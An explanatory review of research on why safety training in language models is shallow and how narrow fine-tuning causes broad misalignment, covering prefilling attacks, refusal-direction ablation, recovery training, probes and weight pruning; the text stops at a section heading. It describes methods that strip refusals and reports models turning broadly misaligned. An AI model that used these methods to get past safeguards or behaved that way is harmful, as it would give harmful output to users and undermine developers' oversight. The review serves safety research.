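# Shallow safety alignment and broad generalization from narrow fine-tuning: how both can be true

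## Two findings about fine-tuning that seem to conflict

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Companies and researchers then fine-tune the assistant again for their own tasks. Two lines of research on fine-tuning have produced results that seem to conflict. The first result is that the training that teaches refusal mostly affects the opening words of a reply, and a little more training undoes it. The second is that fine-tuning on a single narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Whether both can be true, and how deep a model's trained values go if they are, depends on what fine-tuning changes and what researchers measure when they call a change deep.

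### How a language model acquires its behavior

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. If π stands for the model, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

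π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training can therefore make a reply improbable by shrinking any one of the factors, the first included.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to act as an assistant. The next stage is post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example replies and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those replies more probable. Preference training uses judgments about which of two replies is better and adjusts the weights to favor the better one. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human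 feedback, which first turns the judgments into a reward score, and direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs directly.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. Researchers often call the result "safety alignment". Narrow fine-tuning is further training on examples from one restricted task or subject.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing its weight matrices and training a small addition to each, called an adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is their width. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, training a rank-32 adapter adjusts 320,000, and training a rank-1 adapter adjusts 10,000.

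For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called internal activations. Researchers treat each list as a vector and look for directions whose strength in the activations tracks or controls a behavior such as refusal.

To compare two models, researchers often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two next-token distributions P and Q it is

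D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives a refusing and a complying first token a probability of 0.5 each, while the safety-trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that position is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the two models assign identical probabilities at the fortieth token, the divergence there is zero, however harmful the text at that point may be.

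### The two results

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base models token by token and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply to a harmful request starts out compliant, the safety-trained model's probabilities for the remaining tokens stay close to the base model's. They call this shallow safety alignment and link it to how easily fine-tuning weakens refusals. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples remove most refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them too. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama-2 and Gemma, so the result may not hold for every later training recipe.

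The second result comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which reports that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code produced a range of troubling behavior unrelated to coding. Misaligned behavior that appears on unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when the prompt and the misaligned content both fall outside the subject of the training and the change does not come from a loss of capability. A model trained to give bad medical advice does not qualify by giving more of it. Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment in several model families and with very different training data, including incorrect advice in many fields.

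### The argument for a contradiction

Put together, the two results invite an argument of this form:

1. Safety training changes a model little.
2. Narrow fine-tuning changes a model a great deal.
3. Both work by the same kind of weight update.
4. Updates of the same kind should have roughly the same reach.
5. So at least one of the two results is wrong, or means something other than it seems to.

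The third premise holds up fairly well. Supervised fine-tuning makes small adjustments to the weights that raise the probability of the chosen reply's tokens, whether the reply is a refusal or insecure code. Safety training differs in that it usually adds preference training. However, emergent misalignment does not take a far heavier intervention than weakening refusals does. Domingues and colleagues note that both occur with LoRA, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports broad misalignment from full fine-tuning and also from a single rank-1 adapter.

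The fourth premise is weaker. Even within narrow fine-tuning, the same sort of update can generalize very differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment, but not when the accompanying requests state a teaching or research purpose. The reply tokens and training method are the same in both cases, so what the examples imply about the reply evidently matters, and a description of the update leaves that out.

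A larger fault is in how the argument uses "little" and "a great deal". The argument works only if they mark two points on one scale, usually an unstated notion of depth. But the evidence for the first premise concerns where in a reply the probabilities change and how soon further training reverses the change, while the evidence for the second concerns how many subjects a change affects. A model could score low on the first two measures and high on the third without inconsistency. Qi and colleagues briefly make part of this point when discussing related work. They say that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional" and give a model's ability to keep its safety properties after adaptation as another dimension.

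### Four properties that "deep" can mean

*Token-position depth* is how far into a reply safety training changes the model's next-token probabilities. Researchers usually measure it by computing the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base model at each position in a harmful reply to a harmful request. A divergence that falls to near zero after a few tokens indicates a shallow change. Training can extend the change to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a related quantity, the drop in the log-probability of each unsafe token, and reports that teaching the material in a staged order raised the mean drop at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

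*Representational depth* is how far safety training changes the internal states and weights that produce behavior. It is only loosely related to position in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a signal of harmfulness in the model's activations became clearer as a reply went on when it was read at an inserted marker like the one that opens the assistant's turn. The signal stayed unclear when it was read at the last word the model had written. A model's internal states can thus carry information about harm at points where its output shows little sign of it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that they could disable the weights most responsible for harmful replies in safety-trained models with little loss of other abilities. In base models, harmful generation and other abilities were much more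 entangled. They infer that safety training reorganizes the model internally even though the refusals it produces remain brittle.

*Durability* is how well a trained behavior survives further training. For refusals, researchers usually measure the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, before and after a set amount of new training. The results mean little without a description of the new data. Qi and colleagues increased a model's token-position depth by retraining it so that its refusals reached much further into the reply. This made the refusals more durable under fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke them, though often less completely than before the retraining.

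*Breadth* is how many kinds of prompt a trained change affects. For emergent misalignment, researchers estimate it from the share of misaligned replies on prompts outside the training subject. Breadth comes in degrees, though the phrase "broad misalignment" tends to hide this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the base model's internal representation. Prompts nearer the training data tended to get worse replies. The rank correlation between distance and effect averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the effect always shrank as distance grew. A change can also affect few kinds of prompt but persist far into the reply. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for models that write out their reasoning, reports a KL divergence that stays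 high along the reply on safety prompts but is very low on general prompts.

Fine-tuning can cause a broad change that is not durable. Suppose a firm fine-tunes an assistant on a few hundred replies in stiff legal English, and it then answers everything in that style, from recipes to questions about football. An afternoon of training on ordinary conversation removes the style. A change can also appear late in a reply and affect only one kind of request. Suppose a model learns to end its cake recipes, and no other replies, with a warning about nuts. Its probabilities match the original model's for the first three hundred tokens of a recipe, then differ sharply.

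These distinctions remove the formal contradiction. Qi and colleagues found that safety training has low token-position depth and low durability, and Betley and colleagues found considerable breadth in the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Neither result implies anything about the property the other group measured. Safety training may even be broad, since models refuse requests as different as malware and hate speech. There is also some evidence that the two failures have different sources inside the model. When Orgad and colleagues disabled the weights that support harmful replies, emergent misalignment did not decrease.

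The two findings can both be true, but that leaves open why training on one subject changes a model's behavior on others, and whether the shallowness of safety training has anything to do with it.

### The candidate accounts

Four answers recur in the literature.

- **Lost safety training.** Giordani proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes what safety training had put in place, so that the base model's older behavior returns across many subjects at once.
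- **Shared internal directions.** Many behaviors may depend on a few common directions in activation space, in which case training that shifts one of them on a single subject shifts it elsewhere; Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, add that a general misalignment solution fits the training data better than a narrow one.
- **Selection among pretrained characters.** According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad replies makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give them.
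- **Differences of measurement.** Part of the conflict may come from the tests, because studies of refusal and studies of emergent misalignment count different things, and Domingues and colleagues show that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

These accounts overlap. A lost safety behavior and a change of character could both show up as movement along a direction, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, expect the forgetting of earlier training to be entangled with generalization from the new data. Finding common structure does not settle which account is right, because the same components can play different roles in two behaviors, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out. Domingues and colleagues regard the competition among explanations of emergent misalignment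 as unresolved because the explanations rest on different models, datasets and training setups.

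## Why safety training concentrates in the first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models. They prompted the models with HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful.

### Base models can finish a refusal

The safety-trained models open nearly all their refusals in the same few ways. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such openings by placing them at the start of the base models' replies and letting the models continue. The Llama-2 base model's harmful-compliance rate was 68.6% when it wrote the whole reply, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but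 I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the corresponding rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The safety-trained Gemma scored 2.1% without a supplied opening, so on this test five words made the base model about as safe as the safety-trained one.

This result makes sense because base models have read many refusals, and in ordinary writing people who have just declined to do something seldom do it in the next sentence. Safety training can therefore work by a shortcut, making the opening of a refusal probable and leaving the rest to what the model learned in pretraining. The experiment shows only that this shortcut is available. To see whether the training of these two assistants had relied on it, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence at each position.

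They paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, which they generated with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had lost its safeguards. At each position k they gave both models the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and computed

D(π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)).

In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The shortcut would produce this pattern, and Qi and colleagues conclude that current models probably use it.

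Neither model wrote the answers used in this test, so the profile describes how the safety-trained model would continue text that it would almost never produce itself. Some decline with position would also appear whatever the subject, because a passage usually becomes easier to predict as it goes on, and two models that both predict the next word well cannot differ much. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, provide a rough control. At each step they counted the tokens to which the base model gave more probability than the safety-trained model did. On harmful requests with a compliant opening, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from about the fifteenth on. On harmless instructions, it fell from 30 to 25. The comparison is loose, since they set the Llama-3.1 base model against the assistant from the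 earlier Llama-3 release, but it suggests that part of the decline is unrelated to harm. The tokens they found most often were punctuation, formatting and common words, so a KL profile between an assistant and its base model also reflects the style that post-training teaches.

### Two ways to make a harmful reply improbable

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training can make a harmful reply unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The example below uses invented numbers and treats all harmful replies to one request as a single reply. Its probability is the chance of a compliant first token times the chance that harmful text follows.

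| Model | Compliant first token | Harmful rest, given that token | Whole harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Deep safety training | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Both trained models would do equally well on a test that sends plain requests and counts harmful replies. But when the first token of the reply is already supplied, the shallow model continues harmfully half the time, the same rate as before training, while the deep model does so one time in two hundred.

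Llama-2-7B-Chat behaves like the shallow model. Its harmful-compliance rate on plain HEx-PHI requests is close to zero, but it rose to 42.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Chance can have a similar effect, because each token is usually picked with some randomness, which occasionally produces an unlikely opening. When they sampled replies under a range of sampling settings, the rate reached 54.9%.

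### Why ordinary training data leave the rest alone

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training data contain. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the model's own replies. Once the model refuses from the first word, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. In both cases, training almost never includes replies that begin harmfully, where the second factor in the table would matter.

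This explanation fits direct preference optimization (DPO) less well, because the rejected reply in a safety-training pair is often a complete harmful reply, so its later tokens do enter the calculation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation meant to cover both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. "Autoregressive consistency" is their term for the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue in the direction the text has already taken.

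### The gradient argument

Training adjusts the weights using the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the training loss with respect to each weight. The argument depends on how much each token contributes to the gradient.

Before choosing a token, the model computes a score zᵥ, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

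p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(z_u).

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to raise log p(y), where y is the token in the example reply. The derivative of log p(y) with respect to that token's score is 1 − p(y). Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The derivative is 0.98, so training strongly raises that word's score. A few words later, the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your" and the model gives "request" a probability of 0.99. The derivative is now 0.01, so training on "request" has little effect because the model already predicts it.

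Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem in the following steps.

1. They assume that for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token in the training reply a probability above 1 − ε. The assumption covers refusals and harmful replies.
2. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of all the probabilities with respect to all the scores. Its squared size (the sum of its squared entries) is at most 1 − p(y)². After t_c this is less than 2ε.
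3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, then the probabilities after t_c respond to the weights with a strength below C√(2ε).
4. It follows that later tokens contribute little to the gradient. It also follows that the later probabilities hardly move when early tokens drive a change in the weights, and this holds for harmful text as well as for refusals.
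5. After one small update the later tokens are still nearly certain, with a slightly larger ε. The same reasoning then applies to the next update, and so on for a fixed number of updates.

Safety training therefore leaves the token probabilities after position t_c within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The bound also applies to DPO, because its gradient contains the same kind of term for each token of the refusal and of the harmful reply, all scaled by a common multiplier.

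The theorem also requires fixed limits on how strongly the scores and probabilities respond to changes in the weights, and a learning rate small enough for the number of updates. The learning-rate condition limits how far the weights can move, so the result doesn't cover arbitrary amounts of training. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the early tokens, and prove that the model's behavior on later tokens changes little.

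The assumption of near-certainty is the weakest part of the argument. Lyu and colleagues checked it on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening positions and then levelled off, which fits the argument. They argue that probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, but they claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. The difference matters because the strength in step 3 is at most 0.14C when ε = 0.01, but at most C when ε = 0.5, and that second bound rules out nothing because it holds for any distribution.

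The simpler derivative gives a better idea of how much of the argument holds at the measured probabilities. A later token with a probability of 0.5 has a derivative of 0.5, about half that of a very improbable first word. A refusal may also run to several hundred tokens, and the theorem's limit on their combined contribution grows with their number. The argument therefore explains why a single later token counts for less than the first one, but it does not show that all the later tokens together count for less.

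Two things may narrow the gap, though neither follows from the theorem. First, an average of 0.5 can come from a mix of near-certain tokens and a few open choices. Second, when several wordings of a refusal share the probability, as Lyu and colleagues point out, much of the remaining gradient may go toward favoring one wording over another, which would change style more than safety.

Bach and colleagues attribute the same pattern to the tokens' position in the reply rather than to the model's confidence. They argue from the structure of the training loss that later tokens receive a weaker signal because they depend on a longer context, while an early token influences everything after it.

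### Training the model to recover

If safety training misses the later tokens because it never visits harmful text, adding such text to the training data should help. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety-recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply h and a refusal r. The model sees the request followed by the first k tokens of the harmful reply, and training raises the probability of the refusal from there:

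minimize −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ).

Half the time k, the number of harmful tokens before the refusal, was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. Neither human writers nor the model itself would normally write the resulting text, because it breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence and starts to apologize. Qi and colleagues used 256 refusal examples and mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers, so that its other behavior would stay the same.

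After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied in 2.8% of cases when given a 5-token harmful opening, down from 42.1%. With a 40-token opening, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The KL divergence from the base model became much higher at later positions. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate in a standard comparison against an older model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because the original safety data for Llama-2 are not public, Qi and colleagues could only add the examples to a finished model. Including them from the start might work better or worse.

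The success of recovery training fits the missing-data account and the gradient account equally well. Recovery training in effect puts an unexpected word late in the reply. "I cannot" is very improbable after a stretch of harmful text, so its derivative is close to 1 however late it comes. The result is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the view that lateness itself weakens the signal, since a few hundred examples were enough to produce refusals dozens of tokens into a reply.

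Lyu and colleagues repeated the method on newer models with harmful openings fixed at 50 tokens. They then tested openings of different lengths and counted a reply as harmful if no common refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates.

| Model after recovery training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
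| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

The protection weakens as the harmful opening grows longer than those used in training, most abruptly in Llama-3.1, but it is still far better than none. A copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat further trained on plain refusals, without harmful openings, complied 75.3% of the time after a 25-token harmful opening. Extra refusal training of the ordinary kind evidently does not carry over to replies that begin harmfully.

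Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting harmful text well into a refusal could turn the rest of the reply harmful, and that training models to recover from harmful openings only partly protected against this. They infer that extending safety training further into the reply is not enough, and that a model must be able to recover from harmful text at any point. On this view, token depth is a proxy for this more general ability, which is easiest to measure from the start of a reply.

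### Measurements on newer models

Developers have changed their methods since Llama-2 and the first Gemma, but published measurements on the successors of these models still show the same general pattern, though it is not always as strong. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues report that the KL divergence from the base model falls from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones.

They also started four assistants' replies with harmful text and measured how often the models continued it. The harmful-compliance rate was 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% for Qwen-3-8B. On this test, the newer models did worse than the old one. The Llama-2 figure is well below the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues obtained from the same model with other openings, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

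*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that ordinary DPO affects the later tokens as well. The experiments used LoRA to retrain versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had already removed the refusals. The researchers measured how far the log-probability of unsafe tokens fell, averaged over 200 unsafe replies from the test data. With standard DPO, the mean drop at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 in natural logarithms, which makes an unsafe token about 27 times less probable than before, in the geometric average. This does not refute Lyu and colleagues' theorem, whose conditions these runs may not meet, but it suggests that the theorem describes a tendency rather than a strict limit. DPO trains directly on complete harmful replies, which may be why it affects such late positions.

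The staged method in the same study sorts the training pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untreated model's own answer already resembles the safe reply more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and after each stage the current model replaces the reference model against which DPO measures progress. The staged method raised total suppression to about three times that of standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, suppression rose to 9.0, which is 2.7 times the standard DPO figure and slightly less than the overall increase. The staged method therefore seems to have enlarged the change throughout the reply without shifting it toward the end.

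Greater suppression was associated with better recovery, but only up to a point. When the researchers forced a harmful opening, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi. These rates are still considerable, given that the recorded unsafe tokens had become thousands of times less probable. One likely reason is that suppression targets the exact words of one unsafe reply, so a model can still write a different harmful answer, whereas recovery training teaches it to switch to a refusal.

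Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a refusal does not come at the start of their output. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a benchmark that scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. Its final answers were safe 94.6% of the time, while the safety score for its reasoning was 38.0%. This is the same kind of gap between a refusal and the text around it, although the benchmark does not measure safety by token position.

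### The same profile can come from different internal changes

All these measurements concern output probabilities, so they only partly constrain the model's internal states. A high divergence at the first token could come from a small adjustment that favors "I cannot" whenever a request contains certain words, or from a new and elaborate assessment of whether the request is harmful. If both changes produce the same first-token probabilities, they also produce the same KL divergence at that token.

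A low divergence later in a reply is also ambiguous, partly for the reason behind the gradient argument. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one harmful and one safe, and safety training lowers the harmful token's score by 3. If the base model gave the two tokens equal probability, the KL divergence is 0.50. If it gave the harmful token a probability of 0.9997, as it might when completing a half-written word, the same shift produces a divergence of about 0.012. Safety training could therefore change the scores equally at both positions and still appear about forty times weaker at one of them. Average probabilities are nearer 0.5, so this cannot account for the whole decline, but a divergence near zero does not prove that nothing has changed inside the model.

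Recovery training with only 256 examples greatly changed the model's behavior in the middle of a reply. The model may already have represented the harm at that point and only had to learn to act on it. Or it may have learned a fairly mechanical habit of apologizing after harmful text, which would fit the way the protection faded beyond 50 tokens in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Here too, the compliance rates fit both explanations, and only measurements of the activations and weights can distinguish them.

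## What safety training changes inside the model

Researchers have examined models' weights and activations to find out what safety training changes inside them. Unlike the weights, the activations differ from prompt to prompt.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open-weight assistants with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that come between the instruction and the reply, and computed

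r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts, so r points from the typical harmless instruction toward the typical harmful one. Each layer and token position gives a different r. The one selected was the candidate that best controlled refusal on a further set of prompts while changing other behavior little.

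They tested the direction by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction during a run to see how behavior changes. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ were (1, 0) and x were (3, 2), x′ would be (0, 2). They did this at every layer and token, so that the direction could no longer carry any information. To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r at a single layer.

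Removing the direction cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of its replies that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed in most of the models. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

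The direction controls more than the use of stock phrases. The altered Llama-3 model no longer refused requests with sentences like "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb", but it still repeated that sentence when asked to. Safety training had evidently done more than raise the probability of certain opening words.

However, the direction does not account for all safe behavior. After its removal, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when it ran without its default system prompt, which precedes the conversation and includes instructions to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, it complied with only 22.6%. The Qwen models showed no such difference.

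### Different refusals with a shared core

Assistants decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three assistants with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech and help with crimes, but also questions that lack necessary information, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless questions that models wrongly refuse.

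Joad and colleagues found that the directions differed considerably when compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of information or ability.

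Yet steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. Rates this close to the maximum leave little room for differences, but the directions also followed the same general trade-off at lower strengths. The way the model refused did vary, however. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

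Removing the directions revealed larger differences. On a shared set of prompts, removing a direction computed from a single category reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. This is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that removing the safety direction alone suppressed most safety refusals, though the choice of test prompts may explain the discrepancy. The mixed direction's success is consistent with the earlier work, because Arditi and colleagues also drew their harmful instructions from several datasets.

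Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions have in common using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. Each direction is a different mixture that includes the core, which would explain why steering with any of them has similar effects. The analysis covered only the last token before the reply, so these features may reflect the decision to decline more than the assessment that led to it.

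### Recognizing harm and refusing

The difference of means doesn't show what the refusal direction represents. The models refuse the harmful instructions used to compute it and answer the harmless ones, so the difference could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may stand for "harm" or "danger".

Their results for base models suggest that the direction represents harm. They took the direction from each of four assistant models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base model. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, even though base models do not refuse by default. They infer that the direction exists before safety training, which then repurposes it for refusal.

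*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers more direct evidence that a model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It reports that activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens after it clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always agree. Leaving out those formatting tokens lowered refusals of harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmful instructions were unchanged, so refusal depended partly on tokens that contain nothing about harm.

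Steering along the harmfulness direction could also cause refusals, as expected if recognizing harm normally leads to refusing. But in a task the researchers designed to invert the reply, steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects, so the two directions cannot be the same representation. According to Joad and colleagues, Zhang and Sun (2026) likewise divided refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

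Much of safety training's effect could therefore come from connecting a model's existing representation of harm to refusal. The training may need to teach the model little about what harm is.

### Harm signals in the middle of a harmful reply

If recognition and refusal are separate, a model could still recognize a harmful conversation after failing to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The researchers trained the probes to tell harmful from harmless conversations, using 10,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless examples. They sampled the activations every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of the reply.

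In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations from harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate right after the prompt. Later, they became separable only at an inserted assistant-turn marker. Across several model families, probes at the marker classified held-out conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. An inserted line break gave a weaker signal than any token from the marker, so interruption alone does not explain the result.

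The output changes in the opposite way. After the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests. A version given the kind of recovery training introduced by Qi and colleagues did so 47% to 61% of the time. The probe still flagged nearly all such replies in every model tested at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens.

High accuracy shows only that information about harm is present. The signal's growth over the course of the reply is unsurprising, because a longer harmful reply contains more evidence of harm. A base model might carry much the same signal, in which case safety training would account for little of it.

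The models' behavior after the marker is more informative, because it shows whether they can act on the signal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. When the researchers inserted the marker after a 500-token opening and let the model continue, it refused more than 95% of the time. The model could respond to harm in the text so far, but it did so reliably only at the kind of position where safety training teaches refusals. Inserting the marker was less effective in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although the probe worked just as well. This model seems to represent the harm without a strong link between that representation and refusal.

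This makes it more likely that Qi and colleagues' recovery training taught the model to use its existing representation of harm, not just to apologize by habit.

### The weights that support harmful replies

A model that fails to refuse must still compose the harmful text, and Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights it uses to do so. They disabled refusal in a copy of each model, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and scored every weight by its contribution to those answers.

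The loss L for an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability given the request. For a weight W, the score is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the answers. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), provided that the loss is roughly linear over that range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less probable. Strongly negative scores therefore identify weights that support harmful answers.

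Some of these weights also support ordinary language, so Orgad and colleagues scored all weights again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and exempted those that mattered most. They then pruned the rest of the original top-scoring weights by setting them to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

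The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1, with high scores only for those that complied with a harmful request and gave specific, relevant information. Pruned models usually went back to refusing even when their replies began with harmful text. In a harder test, the researchers also disabled refusal. Pruning then lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Pruning removed much of the ability to produce harmful answers, but two of the three models kept a good deal of it.

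Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that support answers to trivia questions, harmful generation declined along with factual accuracy, so the method does not easily separate every ability from others.

The separation was also imperfect. Pruned models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and more often refused harmless questions on topics close to those they had learned to refuse. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance and similar matters, up from 2.3%.

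Different kinds of harmful reply depend on many of the same weights. The researchers identified weights using one category of request, after removing every example that also belonged to the category they would test. Pruning the weights identified from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, but their overlap with the weights for trivia was close to zero.

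### Refusing and producing harm rely on different weights

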